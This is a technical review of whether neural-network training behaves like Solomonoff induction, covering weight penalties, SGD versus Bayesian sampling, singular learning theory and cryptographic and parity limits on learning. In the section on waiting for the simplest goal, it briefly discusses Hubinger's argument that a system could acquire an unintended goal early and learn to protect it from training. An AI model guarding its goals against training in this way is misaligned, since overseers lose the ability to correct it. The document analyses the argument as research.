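For networks without loops, circuit size is a more natural measure than program length. *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* (Jacot, 2026) studies residual networks, in which each layer adds its result to the numbers it received. Its measure of weight size, R, is roughly the sum of the weights' absolute values, each multiplied by how strongly that weight affects the output, rather than the sum of their squares.

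Jacot compares R with the number of AND, OR and NOT gates that a circuit needs to approximate a real-valued function. There is a bound in each direction:

- **From network to circuit.** One can remove most of the connections at random, keeping the influential ones more often. To stay within an error of ε, about R²/ε² connections are enough, and they give a circuit of about that size.
- **From circuit to network.** One can replace AND with the smaller of two numbers, OR with the larger, and NOT with a change of sign. A few units can do each of these, so R grows roughly in proportion to the number of gates, with a surcharge for circuits with many layers.

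Converting a circuit to a network and back can therefore square the number of gates. If the smallest circuit for a function has 1,000 gates, minimising R guarantees only a circuit of about a million gates, even ignoring constants. Jacot suggests the worst case may arise only for functions whose best circuits have very irregular intermediate steps. Without a proof of this, we cannot use the bound to rank a function that needs 1,000 gates above one that needs 100,000.

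R also penalises abrupt changes. A function that jumps from 0 to 1 at some threshold has a tiny circuit and a short program, but the measure Jacot derives from R is infinite for it. Jacot notes that small circuits are worse hypotheses than short programs when the program runs for much longer than its length would suggest.

Like Musat, Jacot leaves the dynamics of training to future work. The hope for a proof is based on convexity. For functions that are hard enough to approximate, an average of functions with small circuits also has a small circuit, up to a constant factor. Methods that improve a solution gradually tend to work better on sets with this property.

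### Small weights in practice

Experiments with ordinary weight decay give less support to the idea that it penalises complexity. D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, trained image classifiers with different step sizes, then lowered the step size to the same value in every run. Runs with the same λ reached the same training error and the same sum of squared weights, but made different numbers of mistakes on new images. Since these runs scored equally on the penalised objective, it cannot explain the difference.

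The theorem allows for this, because the sum of a network's squared weights gives only an upper limit on the complexity of its function. Two networks with equal sums can compute functions of very different complexity, unless each has the smallest weights possible for its function.

D'Angelo and colleagues also found that weight decay had no regularising effect in language models that saw their training data about once, and instead worked like a change in the step size. Weight decay seems to matter more when training repeats the data. *Pre-training under infinite compute*, a 2025 study of repeated data, found that the best λ was 1.6 for a model with 300 million parameters and 3.2 for one with 1.4 billion, compared with a usual value of 0.1.

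In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, runs with strong weight decay learned more slowly at first but ended with lower error. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) found that more repetition of the training data requires stronger decay. These results show that decay can improve generalisation, but they don't show that it does so by favouring short programs.

*A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025) tests this more directly by starting from small recurrent networks that already solve simple language tasks perfectly, such as predicting strings of a's followed by equally many b's. An evolutionary search then modified each network to improve its score under different penalties. On the a's and b's, the perfect network had a description of 139 bits. With a penalty on squared weights, the search replaced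 it with a 600-bit network that needed 11% more bits than the optimum to encode the test strings. With a penalty on description length, the search kept a 139-bit network.

When the search could change the weights but not the wiring, the squared penalty did much less harm on this task, though the description still grew to 268 bits. Gradient descent with the usual penalties also moved networks away from perfect solutions on the three tasks where Abudy and colleagues could apply it.

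Precision accounts for part of the mismatch between small weights and short programs. The weight 0.02234 is smaller than 0.1, but it takes more bits to write down because it is 1117/50,000 as a fraction, while 0.1 is 1/10. The later digits of small weights can hold a lot of information, which is why Musat's theorem requires constant precision.

### Penalising description length directly

Since squared weights are an imperfect stand-in for program length, one could train on description length itself. In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw and colleagues define an objective that adds the bits needed to describe the network to the bits needed to encode the training answers with its help. They prove that some objectives of this kind for transformers are optimal in the limit, meaning that as the number of layers and the context grow, the smallest achievable total comes within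 a constant of the best total for any program. This guarantee is tighter than Musat's, which bounds only a ratio.

The proof stores a program in a series of adjustable prompt tokens and uses the other weights as an interpreter. To make the objective suitable for gradient descent, Shaw and colleagues replace each exact weight with a probability distribution and add a penalty for how far it departs from a shared prior. The prior can have several narrow peaks, so weights that cluster around a few values incur little penalty. Weights that the network doesn't use can follow the prior and incur none, which avoids the penalty in ordinary networks for silencing idle units. The single bell curve implied by weight decay gives a weaker guarantee, because each bit of the program then takes more than one bit to store.

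Shaw and colleagues tested the objective on parity, with 100,000 training strings of up to 20 bits and test strings of 21 to 40 bits. They compared networks that started from random weights with one whose weights they had compiled from a short program.

| Start | Objective | Bits to describe the network | Accuracy on training strings | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ordinary error | not measured | 100% | 56.4% |
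| Random | Description length | 2,800,000 | 100% | 60.4% |
| Compiled program | Description length | 870 | 100% | 100% |

The objective strongly favours the compiled network, whose description is more than 3,000 times shorter, but training from random weights did not come close to it. Replacing the Adam optimiser with plain gradient descent made the fit to the training strings much worse.

To find out why, Shaw and colleagues trained a two-layer network to copy four bits, using an objective that rewards short descriptions. Even on this small task, training did not find the shortest description. Its best run from random weights reached a total length of 337 bits, while their hand-made solution took 99. The shared prior had collapsed into a single broad peak in the trained network, whereas the hand-made solution used several narrow ones.

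## Training as a search that starts somewhere and stops early

Shaw and colleagues' training runs did not find a much shorter solution to their copying task. Bayesian updating would have taken that solution into account, because it assigns a probability to every hypothesis, however hard it is to find. Gradient descent moves from one setting of the weights to a nearby one until the engineers end the run, often because the compute budget has run out.

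Let P(f) be the network prior and S a set of training examples with correct labels. Bayes's rule then gives each function f the posterior probability

P_B(f | S) = P(f) / P(S) if f fits every example in S, and 0 otherwise,

where P(S) is the total prior probability of all the functions that fit. One could sample from this distribution by drawing all the weights at random, checking them against S, and starting again until a draw fits. Engineers instead use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the slope of the error at each step from a small random batch of examples. Let P_SGD(f | S) be the probability that a run ends at f, given random starting weights and a random order of examples. If P_SGD were equal to P_B, measurements of random networks would predict what training produces.

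### Why the two might agree

One possible reason is the noise in SGD. Each batch gives a slightly wrong slope, so the weights move like a particle that rolls downhill while random knocks push it about. Physicists describe such a particle with the Langevin equation. In the long run, the probability of finding it at the weights w is proportional to

e^(−C(w)/T),

where T is the temperature, or strength of the knocks, and C(w) is the total training error plus any penalty on the weights. If C measures error as log loss in natural units, this is the Bayesian posterior when T = 1. At other temperatures the odds are wrong. Suppose two settings of the weights have values of C that differ by 10. The better one is about 22,000 times as probable at T = 1, but only about 150 times as probable at T = 2.

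*A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) describes when SGD would follow this equation. The noise must be the same everywhere in weight space and equally strong in every direction, with a strength corresponding to T = 1. Training must also run long enough to reach the long-run distribution. Ordinary training violates these conditions. For example, when a network fits all its examples almost perfectly, every batch gives a slope close to zero, so the noise nearly disappears.

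*Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) analyses SGD with a constant learning rate (the step size). SGD then moves to an optimum and bounces around it, and with the right settings the bouncing approximates Bayesian inference within that region of weight space. However, a run that stays around one optimum cannot be used to compare it with a distant one, and engineers usually lower the learning rate over time, which reduces the bouncing.

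The other possible reason applies even to short training runs. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) compare the volume of weight space that computes a function with the set of starting points from which training reaches it. If one function has 10^20 times the volume of another, more starting points will probably lead to it too. Biologists have found that evolution similarly tends to reach the RNA shapes that many gene sequences produce, because it comes across them first. The argument works only if the differences in volume are large enough to outweigh everything else that affects the path of training.

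### A million training runs

Mingard and colleagues tested this directly in the study that Hubinger cites for low path dependence. They trained a network with two layers of 1,024 units to classify handwritten digits from MNIST as odd or even. They stopped training as soon as the network classified all 10,000 training images correctly, then recorded its outputs on 100 other images. They repeated this a million times and counted two networks as the same function if their classifications of those 100 images all matched. About 10^30 sets of classifications are possible.

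No one could draw random weights until they fit 10,000 images, so for the Bayesian side, Mingard and colleagues drew a million samples from the Gaussian distribution that describes infinitely wide networks. A computer can sample from this distribution directly.

The trained networks misclassified 1.88% of the test images on average, and the Bayesian samples 1.61%. The two sets shared 913 functions, which accounted for 97.7% of the training runs and 99.96% of the Bayesian samples. The same few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability under each method, and their frequencies under the two typically differed by less than a factor of ten.

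Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement, though sometimes looser, for networks that classified film reviews, radar signals and photographs of clothing, and for four other optimisers. The film-review experiment used 45,000 training reviews, 50 test reviews and 10,000 runs. On MNIST, the agreement tightened as the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 images.

A factor of ten corresponds to about three bits of program length, so for common functions the match is close even on the scale of the simplicity argument. But a million runs cannot measure probabilities much below one in a million, or 2^−20. Nobody has checked whether a function 30 bits less probable than the most common one under Bayes's rule is also 30 bits less probable after training. Mingard and colleagues conjecture that the match extends to such rare functions. The test and training images also came from the same collection,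 so the experiment could not have revealed a difference between two systems that differ only on unfamiliar inputs.

### Guessing until the weights fit

For very small training sets, one can sample the posterior directly. In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) repeatedly drew all of a network's weights at random until it classified every training image correctly. This method, which they call guess-and-check, uses no gradients, yet its test accuracy was comparable to that of SGD. They conclude that networks can generalise without any special bias from gradient descent. Their explanation, the volume hypothesis, is that solutions which generalise well take up more of weight space than solutions which generalise poorly.

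*Loss landscape is all you need*, a set of slides by Chiang, Ni and colleagues for a talk on this work, describes experiments with LeNet, a small image classifier with just over 10,000 weights. The network learned to separate two classes of images from between 2 and 32 examples, and the test set had 10,000 images. The same network can fit its training images and still get all 10,000 test images wrong, so good results were not inevitable. But the method soon becomes too slow as the number of examples grows. If a network had no inductive bias, a random draw would fit 32 yes-or-no labels about once in 4.3 billion attempts, and each further example would double the expected number of attempts.

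Chiang and colleagues also had to compare networks with equal training loss, because most random guesses that classify the training images correctly have a fairly high loss. Without this adjustment, SGD generalises much better. Volume may therefore explain why networks at a given loss generalise, but gradient descent still contributes by reaching lower losses. For larger training sets, they used two other gradient-free methods, which generalised about as well as SGD. They acknowledge that this result does not directly support the volume hypothesis. Both methods are also local searches, since they improve an existing solution by small changes.

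Later experiments disagree about how much SGD adds. Chiang and colleagues found that wider networks generalised better even with guess-and-check. Peleg and Hein also compared random and trained networks on small training sets in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024), but found that the benefit of width came from SGD. Extra depth made both kinds of network generalise worse, which they attribute to the architecture. Ebtekar and colleagues cite Chiang's result and a 2026 extension to binary networks, in which the advantage of gradient training over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew.

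More data can also change which solutions take up the most volume in weight space. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) measured these volumes with different amounts of training data. They found solutions that generalise well but take up so little volume that training is unlikely to find them. With more data, these solutions became large relative to other solutions.

### Where training departs from Bayes

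In the Langevin picture, the temperature is roughly proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size, so both settings should affect which functions training finds. Mingard and colleagues tested this on MNIST with log loss and Adam, a variant of SGD that adapts the step size for each weight.

| Batch size | Learning rate | Average test error |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | standard | 1.13% |
| 128 | standard | 2.20% |
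| 512 | standard | 2.67% |
| 512 | four times standard | 2.14% |

The second and last rows have the same ratio of learning rate to batch size and nearly the same error. The most common functions also had very similar frequencies in these two sets of runs. However, the effect of batch size depends on the measure of error. With squared error, larger batches improved generalisation. The choice of optimiser also made a visible difference, but it was smaller than the differences in probability between functions.

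Very small steps changed the results more. Mingard and colleagues also examined a mathematical limit of gradient descent in which the layers are infinitely wide and the steps infinitely small. About a third of the ordinary SGD runs produced functions that this limit did not produce.

The match between trained networks and Bayesian samples broke down when 20% of the training images had random labels. The trained networks then got 13.4% of the test images wrong, compared with 5.8% for the Bayesian samples. Functions that appeared in both sets made up 99.3% of the Bayesian samples but only 24.3% of the training runs. Random labels weaken the posterior's preference for particular functions, so we would expect this if training follows volume only when the differences in volume are very large.

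Physicists use the Wang–Landau method to estimate volumes too small for guess-and-check to find. A random walk moves through weight space, and each visit to a combination of training error and test accuracy adds a penalty that makes returning to it less likely. The total penalty each combination needs for the visits to even out gives the logarithm of its volume. *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to networks with up to a million weights, on tasks ranging from separating two spirals of points to predicting the properties of polymers.

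At the same training error, the solutions with the most volume generally did better on new data than those SGD reached. Yang and colleagues conclude that SGD is slightly biased towards worse solutions but usually does well anyway because good ones take up so much space. The difference was greater in narrow networks and, on a spiral task, disappeared at a width of 1,000. Mingard's MNIST network was about that wide, which may be one reason training and Bayesian sampling agreed so well there.

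Training and sampling may find networks in different parts of weight space, even when those networks give the same answers. *The Grokked Illusion* (Zhang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) compares two one-layer transformers, each with about 215,000 weights, that add two numbers modulo 67. One was trained with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, and the other was found by Wang–Landau sampling. Both answered every test question correctly, and their squared weights had the same sum. But one of the AdamW network's attention matrices effectively used about 2 independent directions, while the same matrix in the sampled network used about 97.

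Zhang and colleagues then trained both networks to memorise 500 random examples while continuing to train them on the original ones. The AdamW network's accuracy on the original test questions fell to about 75%, and the sampled network's to about 95%. When the new examples followed a rule similar to the original one, the gap was much smaller. The experiment used only one starting network of each kind, and the AdamW network had the lower training loss at the start, so the volume of weight space may not explain the whole difference. The results still show that networks with the same test answers can respond very differently to further training.

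Differences between random seeds are harder to interpret, because a Bayesian sampler also gives different results on different draws. Repeating the MNIST training with new seeds produced more than 900 different functions, and that experiment is the best evidence that SGD resembles Bayesian sampling. If changing the seed or the order of the data changes what a network learns, as in the repeated fine-tunings of BERT that Hubinger cites, this counts against the claim that similar runs end at much the same solution. Testing whether the results still follow the posterior would require counting how often each outcome occurs, which could mean thousands of complete training runs for a large language model.

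### Measuring the room around a solution

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, describes how a Bayesian learner divides its probability among regions of weight space. Take a solution with an average log loss of L per training example, and let n be the number of examples. One can estimate the posterior weight of the region around it as follows:

1. If a nearby point has an average loss of L + ε, the data make it less probable than the solution itself by a factor of e^(−nε). Only points with ε up to about 1/n therefore matter much.
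2. For small ε, the volume of the points within ε of the lowest loss shrinks roughly as ε^λ. The number λ is the learning coefficient.
3. With ε = 1/n, the region's posterior weight is about e^(−nL) · n^(−λ).
4. The free energy is minus the natural logarithm of this weight, or about **n·L + λ·log n**. Regions with low free energy get most of the probability.

Suppose a network has d weights and the loss rises quadratically in every direction from its minimum. The points with loss within ε of the minimum form a ball whose radius is proportional to √ε, so its volume shrinks as ε^(d/2) and λ = d/2. If k of the weights have no effect near the solution, λ falls to (d − k)/2. A small λ therefore means that many changes to the weights leave the function nearly the same.

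With a million examples, each extra unit of λ reduces a region's probability by a factor of a million, or about 20 bits. The term λ·log n grows with the number of examples, n, because the region around a solution contains many slightly different functions, and more data rule out more of them. The universal prior, by contrast, weights a program only by its length.

For example, suppose solution A has a loss of 0.101 and λ = 10, and solution B has a loss of 0.100 and λ = 100. With a million examples, B's lower loss reduces its free energy by 1,000, but its larger λ adds about 1,243, so a Bayesian learner prefers A. With ten million examples, the figures are 10,000 and 1,451, so it prefers B. The preference switches at about 1.3 million examples. Gradient descent may stay at A beyond that point, because there may be no downhill path from A to B.

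The problem is worse when A and B have equal losses. If both had a loss of 0.100, a million examples would make A about 10^540 times as probable as B. A network already at B could still stay there, because the slope at B depends only on the loss nearby and not on the large volume around A. Noise may move the weights towards a lower λ near B, but gradient descent can still end far from A, the solution that the posterior favours overall.

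The learning coefficient λ is also only partly connected to program length. In *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, Bushnaq refers to a result of Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge for noisy Turing machines, in which λ is, in a sense, a lower bound on Kolmogorov complexity. A short program would then guarantee a small λ, but the converse would not follow.

### Vaintrob's objection

In the same discussion, Dmitry Vaintrob objects that what SGD can find matters even more than the prior. He thinks training favours the most efficient solution that is a small change from the network's current one, rather than the most efficient solution overall. A "learning story", a series of learnable steps, must therefore lead from a typical starting point to the final algorithm. In his view, the solution that the true Bayesian prior favours is not learnable in any interesting real-world case.

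Vaintrob's examples are parity, which is very hard to learn from scratch, and networks trained on group operations, such as addition modulo a number. He expects such networks to learn an algorithm with more separate parts than the optimal one, because training can find the parts individually. Kaarel compares this with the wheel, a simple idea that evolution has struggled to produce. He thinks that SGD could not directly invent most mathematical concepts at any scale that fits in the universe, though a system produced by SGD might invent them by thinking.

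Bushnaq agrees with Vaintrob about findability, and describes the slides that started the discussion as a "0-th order toy story". But he does not think local search rules out distant discoveries. Each solution affects which problems the learner tries next, so a long series of small steps can lead to methods, such as formal logic, that no single step could reach. Vaintrob still considers the prior worth studying. Taken together, their views imply that the prior affects which solutions are likely, but only among those that training can reach. This is a much weaker claim than the discussion's title suggests.

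In later comments, Kaarel also says he suspects, from rough calculations with Vaintrob and an AI model, that infinitely wide networks generalise poorly on yes-or-no functions of bits and behave more like a curve-fitting method than one that favours small circuits. He warns that he may be wrong. Mingard and colleagues used this infinite-width limit to calculate their Bayesian posterior. If Kaarel is right, SGD could match that posterior closely on MNIST without having much in common with Solomonoff induction.

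### Waiting for the simplest goal

Mingard's networks fitted their training data, and when the researchers continued one set of runs for 64 more passes through the data, the agreement with the posterior hardly changed. Language models usually stop at a different kind of point, because no model can predict every next word of ordinary text with certainty, and engineers often end general training while the loss is still falling. More training would then have changed the resulting function, and there is no reason to assume that it is the simplest one with its level of loss.

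*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) measures the volume of weight space around a trained network in which its behaviour stays nearly the same. A smaller volume indicates a more complex function. The volume shrank during language-model training, and it was smaller for networks that had overfitted their data than for those that generalised well. The paper presents its results as support for the volume hypothesis. But the language models' functions became more complex by this measure as the models learned more detail, so the trend is no evidence that longer training makes a model replace what it has learned with something simpler.

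The claim that training will eventually find the simplest goal needs an estimate of how long that would take. Suppose a system has learned a goal that earns high reward, and a simpler goal would produce the same behaviour in training. Both goals have the same training error, so the gradient of that error does not push the system from one to the other. Weight decay and noise might, but the parameter settings in between may perform worse than either, forming a barrier. If training is modelled as Langevin dynamics, the time needed to cross this barrier grows exponentially with its height divided by the temperature. For a barrier of height 50 and a temperature of 1, crossing takes on the order of 10^21 steps, far more than any training run.

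Simplicity could still matter when the system first acquires a goal. If one goal occupies vastly more of weight space than another, training will probably find it first, as it does with common functions on MNIST. There is much less reason to expect this when the goals differ by only a few bits, since the choice of learning rate or batch size could outweigh that difference. A goal whose description is short only in terms of concepts the network learns later also has no such advantage early on.

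None of this makes the first goal likely to be the intended one. Early stopping also doesn't affect Hubinger's separate argument for deception under high path dependence, in which a system acquires an unintended goal early and then learns enough about its training to protect that goal.

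## Functions that are short to describe and infeasible to learn

Longer training may get a network past a barrier between two solutions. But there are some functions it cannot learn with any feasible amount of training, even though their programs are short and run almost instantly.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

In 1963, Putnam argued against the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who was looking for a formal method of inductive inference. Such a method should eventually detect every computable pattern, and to count as a method it should itself be computable. Sterkenburg explains that no predictor meets both conditions because, for any computable predictor, a program can run it and always output a next bit that the predictor does not favour.

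The program for the resulting sequence is barely longer than the program for the predictor. If the code that sets up and trains a network takes a million bits, the program for the sequence takes a million bits plus a few instructions. M's total loss on that sequence is therefore at most slightly more than a million bits, while the network's total loss grows without limit because it loses at least one bit at every step.

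This argument does not apply to M because M is not computable. A computer can approach M(x) from below by running more and more programs, but predicting the next bit requires a ratio of two such values, and Sterkenburg shows that no program can approach this ratio from below. Successive estimates can move away from the right value as well as towards it, so nobody can tell when to stop.

Producing the diagonal sequence takes longer than running the learner, because each bit requires a run of the learner. Ordinary data are unlikely to have this form. Learners also fail on some cryptographic functions that are quick to compute.

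### A function with a 256-bit key

A pseudorandom function F takes a secret key k and an input x and returns an output, here a single bit. Anyone with the key can compute F_k(x) in microseconds. The defining assumption is that without the key, no efficient procedure can distinguish the outputs from coin tosses with more than a negligible advantage. Engineers use ciphers such as AES, the standard method of encrypting stored data, as if they had this property.

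A 256-bit key k is drawn at random. A learner predicts F_k(1), F_k(2), F_k(3) and so on, and sees the correct value after each prediction.

One program in the universal prior contains the code for F, which takes c bits, followed by the 256-bit key. By the dominance bound, M therefore loses at most 256 + c bits in total. A predictor that has the code for F and averages over all 2^256 possible keys would rule out about half of the remaining wrong keys with each answer. After 300 answers, the chance that any wrong key survives is about one in 18 trillion, so the predictions are almost certainly right from then on.

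Suppose an efficient learner's loss on F_k averaged noticeably less than one bit per answer. Someone could then use the learner to test whether a box contained F_k or a source of coin tosses. Every predictor has an expected loss of at least one bit per answer on coin tosses, so a lower average would indicate that the box contained F_k. The assumption rules out such a test. An efficient learner therefore loses about a million bits over a million answers. This holds for every neural network that anyone could feasibly train, whatever its architecture or optimiser. Trying all the keys would take about 10^77 attempts.

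The example doesn't contradict Ebtekar and colleagues, who present Solomonoff induction as the optimum for unlimited compute, but it limits what their regret theorem implies for real systems. If the oracle string q includes the code for F, a predictor with the key built in can beat M^q by only about 256 bits, whereas the same key would save an efficient learner almost a million bits.

The first result of this kind dates from 1986. Goldreich and colleagues showed that if one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute and hard to invert), no efficient method can learn all circuits of a certain modest size. Kearns and Valiant (1994), in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, extended this to much weaker devices by treating an eavesdropper as a learner:

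1. Alice publishes a function f that everyone can compute but only she can invert, using a secret.
2. The eavesdropper, Eve, picks messages x, computes f(x) and collects as many pairs of f(x) and x as she likes. These pairs are labelled examples of the inverse function.
3. If Eve could learn the inverse from examples, she could read any message sent to Alice.
4. The inverse nevertheless has a small circuit, which Alice's secret determines.

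From this, Kearns and Valiant prove that an efficient learner for Boolean formulae, finite automata or constant-depth threshold circuits would break the RSA cryptosystem, even if it did only slightly better than guessing. Functions can therefore be hard to learn even when very shallow circuits compute them. Constant-depth threshold circuits define the class TC0, which contains a transformer's forward pass. The result applies to learners that must work on any distribution of examples, so it leaves open methods that work on particular distributions.

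The same reasoning limits what theorems about the best possible weights can tell us about trained networks. If gradient descent always found the weights with the lowest training error, it could learn every function that runs in polynomial time. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021) point out in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* that mild cryptographic assumptions rule out learning all such functions. Musat's theorem about small weights and short programs concerns such an optimum. Given enough answers from a keyed function, the optimum would presumably be a network with the key stored in its weights, and no feasible training run would find it.

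### Whether the assumptions still hold

Nobody has proved that pseudorandom functions exist. A proof would show that P does not equal NP, meaning that some problems are much harder to solve than their solutions are to check. Knodel still treats that question as open in December 2026 in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (2026). Knodel argues that weakening an assumption does not necessarily break a particular cipher, and that even a proof that P equals NP would matter only if it led to fast enough methods.

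Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how researchers used the model Claude Mythos Preview to find a new attack on a version of AES with fewer rounds of scrambling. That version had seven rounds and a 128-bit key, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES* (2026). Full AES has ten rounds with a 128-bit key and fourteen with a 256-bit key. Anthropic reports that the attack does not affect systems in use.

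In November an internal Claude model found a quantum attack on some problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. New encryption standards rely on these problems being hard. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a panel of cryptographers, explains that the attack exploits the extra algebraic structure of certain lattices. The panel reports no improvement in attacks that run on ordinary computers or in attacks on lattices without that structure. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) adds that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 operations even at the standards' lowest security level, and that rumours that RSA had been broken were false.

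CIRG expects the attack to improve, but it doesn't help ordinary computers, which are what networks train on. The keyed example also doesn't depend on lattices. It is closer to hash functions, which turn data into short fingerprints. Ben-Sasson (2026) argues in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?* that schemes built on hash functions are less patterned than lattices and so more resistant to AI, though he runs a company in this field. If AES were broken, any other pseudorandom function would work equally well in the example.

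### Parity on 200 bits

Parity functions give a limit on gradient training that doesn't depend on any unproven assumption. A parity function on 200 input bits outputs 1 if an odd number of the bits in a fixed subset S are 1. A program can compute it using 200 bits to specify S and a few instructions to calculate the parity.

An old method from algebra finds S quickly. Write s1 = 1 if the first position belongs to S and s1 = 0 if not, and likewise for the other positions. Each example then gives an equation in which 1 + 1 = 0. With three input bits, suppose the examples are these:

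- Input 110 has answer 1, so s1 + s2 = 1.
- Input 011 has answer 1, so s2 + s3 = 1.
- Input 111 has answer 0, so s1 + s2 + s3 = 0.

Subtracting the first equation from the third gives s3 = 1. The second then gives s2 = 0, and the first gives s1 = 1. This method is called Gaussian elimination. For 200 bits, 210 random examples determine S with probability above 99.9%, and a laptop can solve for S in a fraction of a second, using about eight million single-bit operations.

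Gradient training adjusts weights instead of solving equations. Write each answer y as 1 or −1, and let the error on an example be half of (f(x) − y)², where f(x) is the network's output. The slope for one weight is then

average of f(x)·g(x) − average of y·g(x),

where g(x) is the rate at which the output changes with that weight. Only the second average depends on the rule. On uniformly random inputs, it contains almost no information about S, for the following reasons:

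1. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so their correlation is zero. A guess that gets 199 of the 200 positions right predicts the answer no better than a guess that gets them all wrong.
2. Because the 2^200 parities are all uncorrelated with one another, the squares of their correlations with any single g add up to at most 1, if g stays between −1 and 1.
3. The typical correlation is therefore no larger than about 2^−100, or 10^−30.
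4. For almost every S, the slope is the same to about thirty decimal places. Detecting the difference above the random variation between batches would take around 2^200 examples.

Michael Kearns expressed this limitation in a general form in 1998 with the statistical-query model. The learner asks for the average of some quantity between −1 and 1, without seeing individual examples, and receives an answer accurate to within a tolerance τ. By step 2, at most 1/τ² parities can have a correlation above τ with that quantity. For all the others, the learner may receive the answer that coin-toss labels would give. Each query therefore rules out at most 1/τ² parities.

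With a tolerance of one in a million, each query rules out at most 10^12 of the 1.6 × 10^60 parities on 200 bits. If each training step of a network with a billion weights counts as a billion queries, training needs at least about 10^39 steps. This bound is proven for every learner that works only from averages, including any not yet invented, but it does not apply to other learners.

Mingard and colleagues trained small networks that learned parity on seven bits from 100 examples. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because seven bits have only 128 possible subsets.

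### Sparse parity

If S contains only k of the n bits, the number of possible subsets is much smaller. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) tested whether ordinary training can find S in this case. The experiments used 10, 20 or 30 input bits, of which 2, 3 or 4 mattered, and fifteen network configurations, some with just one unit. For every combination of these settings, there was at least one learning rate at which at least 20% of the 25 runs reached perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps. A simplified transformer also succeeded, though less reliably.

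In most configurations the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then fell suddenly. The finishing times contradict one explanation this pattern could suggest, that SGD wanders at random until it hits the right subset. A random search would sometimes finish early, but none of a million runs finished much sooner than the typical one. The finishing time also depended mainly on the initial weights and hardly at all on which examples the network saw.

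Barak and colleagues trace the success to a small difference in the slopes at the start of training. With bits written as 1 and −1, the slope for a unit's weight on input bit i depends on the average of y · x_i times a function of the unit's total input. If bit i belongs to S, then y · x_i is a parity of k − 1 bits, because x_i cancels. If bit i is not in S, y · x_i is a parity of k + 1 bits. A simple unit usually correlates more strongly with the parity of fewer bits, so the weights on relevant bits grow slightly faster, and the network makes steady progress that doesn't show in the error.

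The difference shrinks quickly as k grows. In the statistical-query model, the number of queries needed grows roughly as n^k, and the number of steps in the experiments grew at a similar rate. For larger n, the number of steps grew faster than the trend on small problems.

When every label is correct, Gaussian elimination again solves the problem easily, but a single wrong label adds a false equation that can spoil the solution. Barak and colleagues report a common belief that every method needs about n^k steps even at a very low rate of wrong labels. This conjecture, first stated explicitly in 2003, has not been proved, unlike the statistical-query bound.

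The length of a rule can be a very poor guide to how much training it needs. Consider two rules that depend on the same 11 of 1,000 input bits, which take about 84 bits to specify. One returns the parity of those 11 bits, and the other returns their majority value. The two programs have nearly the same length, so the universal prior gives them similar weights. Under the majority rule, each of the 11 bits matches the answer about 62% of the time, so a thousand examples are enough to identify them. Under the parity rule, no group of fewer than 11 bits correlates with the answer, and there are about 2 × 10^25 possible sets of 11 bits to distinguish.

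### A network built to learn anything learnable

The limit on averages does not cover SGD that trains on one example at a time. Abbe and Sandon (2020) prove in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* that if some algorithm can learn a family of functions in polynomial time, this form of SGD can match its accuracy almost exactly, using a network of polynomial size with suitable initial weights. A program can construct these weights quickly, and they don't depend on which function in the family the network has to learn.

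The proof builds a network that emulates the learning algorithm. The weight updates serve as the algorithm's memory, and the rest of the network carries out its steps. Such a network can learn parity by imitating Gaussian elimination. The result also holds when the weights have limited precision and the gradients contain some noise.

With large batches, Abbe and Sandon prove the opposite. If each step adds noise of size σ to the gradient, the error rate on new examples is at least

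1/2 − (J/σ) · (1/m + CP)^(1/4).

m is the batch size, and J is the total size of the gradients when the same network trains on random labels. CP is the average squared correlation between two functions drawn from the family, which is 2^−200 for parities on 200 bits. With an unlimited batch, the last factor is 2^−50, or about 10^−15, so the network does hardly better than chance unless J/σ is enormous. But the factor is about 1 with a batch of one, and the bound may then not limit the network's accuracy at all.

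Abbe, Kamath and colleagues relate the two results through the precision ρ of the gradients. A specially built network can imitate any learner that works from examples if the batch size is below 1/(8ρ). When the batch size is much larger than log(n)/ρ², SGD can do no more than a statistical-query learner. If ρ is about 0.001, the first range ends at about 128 examples and the second begins above a million. The theorems do not cover batch sizes between these ranges.

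In practice, engineers use standard architectures and random initial weights. Abbe and Sandon conjecture that training such a network fails whenever the target's average squared correlation with a random network shrinks faster than any inverse polynomial as the input grows, even with small batches and no added noise. If they are right, parity is hard because of the standard architectures and random initial weights, since other methods learn it easily. No choice of architecture would help with the keyed function, because the universality result covers only functions that some efficient algorithm can already learn.

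### Priors that count running time

A natural response is to replace the universal prior with one that also penalises slow programs. Levin's complexity Kt adds the logarithm of the running time to the length:

Kt(x) = the smallest value of |p| + log2 t(p, x) over all programs p that print x,

where t(p, x) is the number of steps p takes. Doubling the running time therefore costs as much as one extra bit of program. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the first speed prior in 2002. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, add a second, which follows Kt directly:

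S_Kt(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|) / t(p, x), summed over the programs p that print x.

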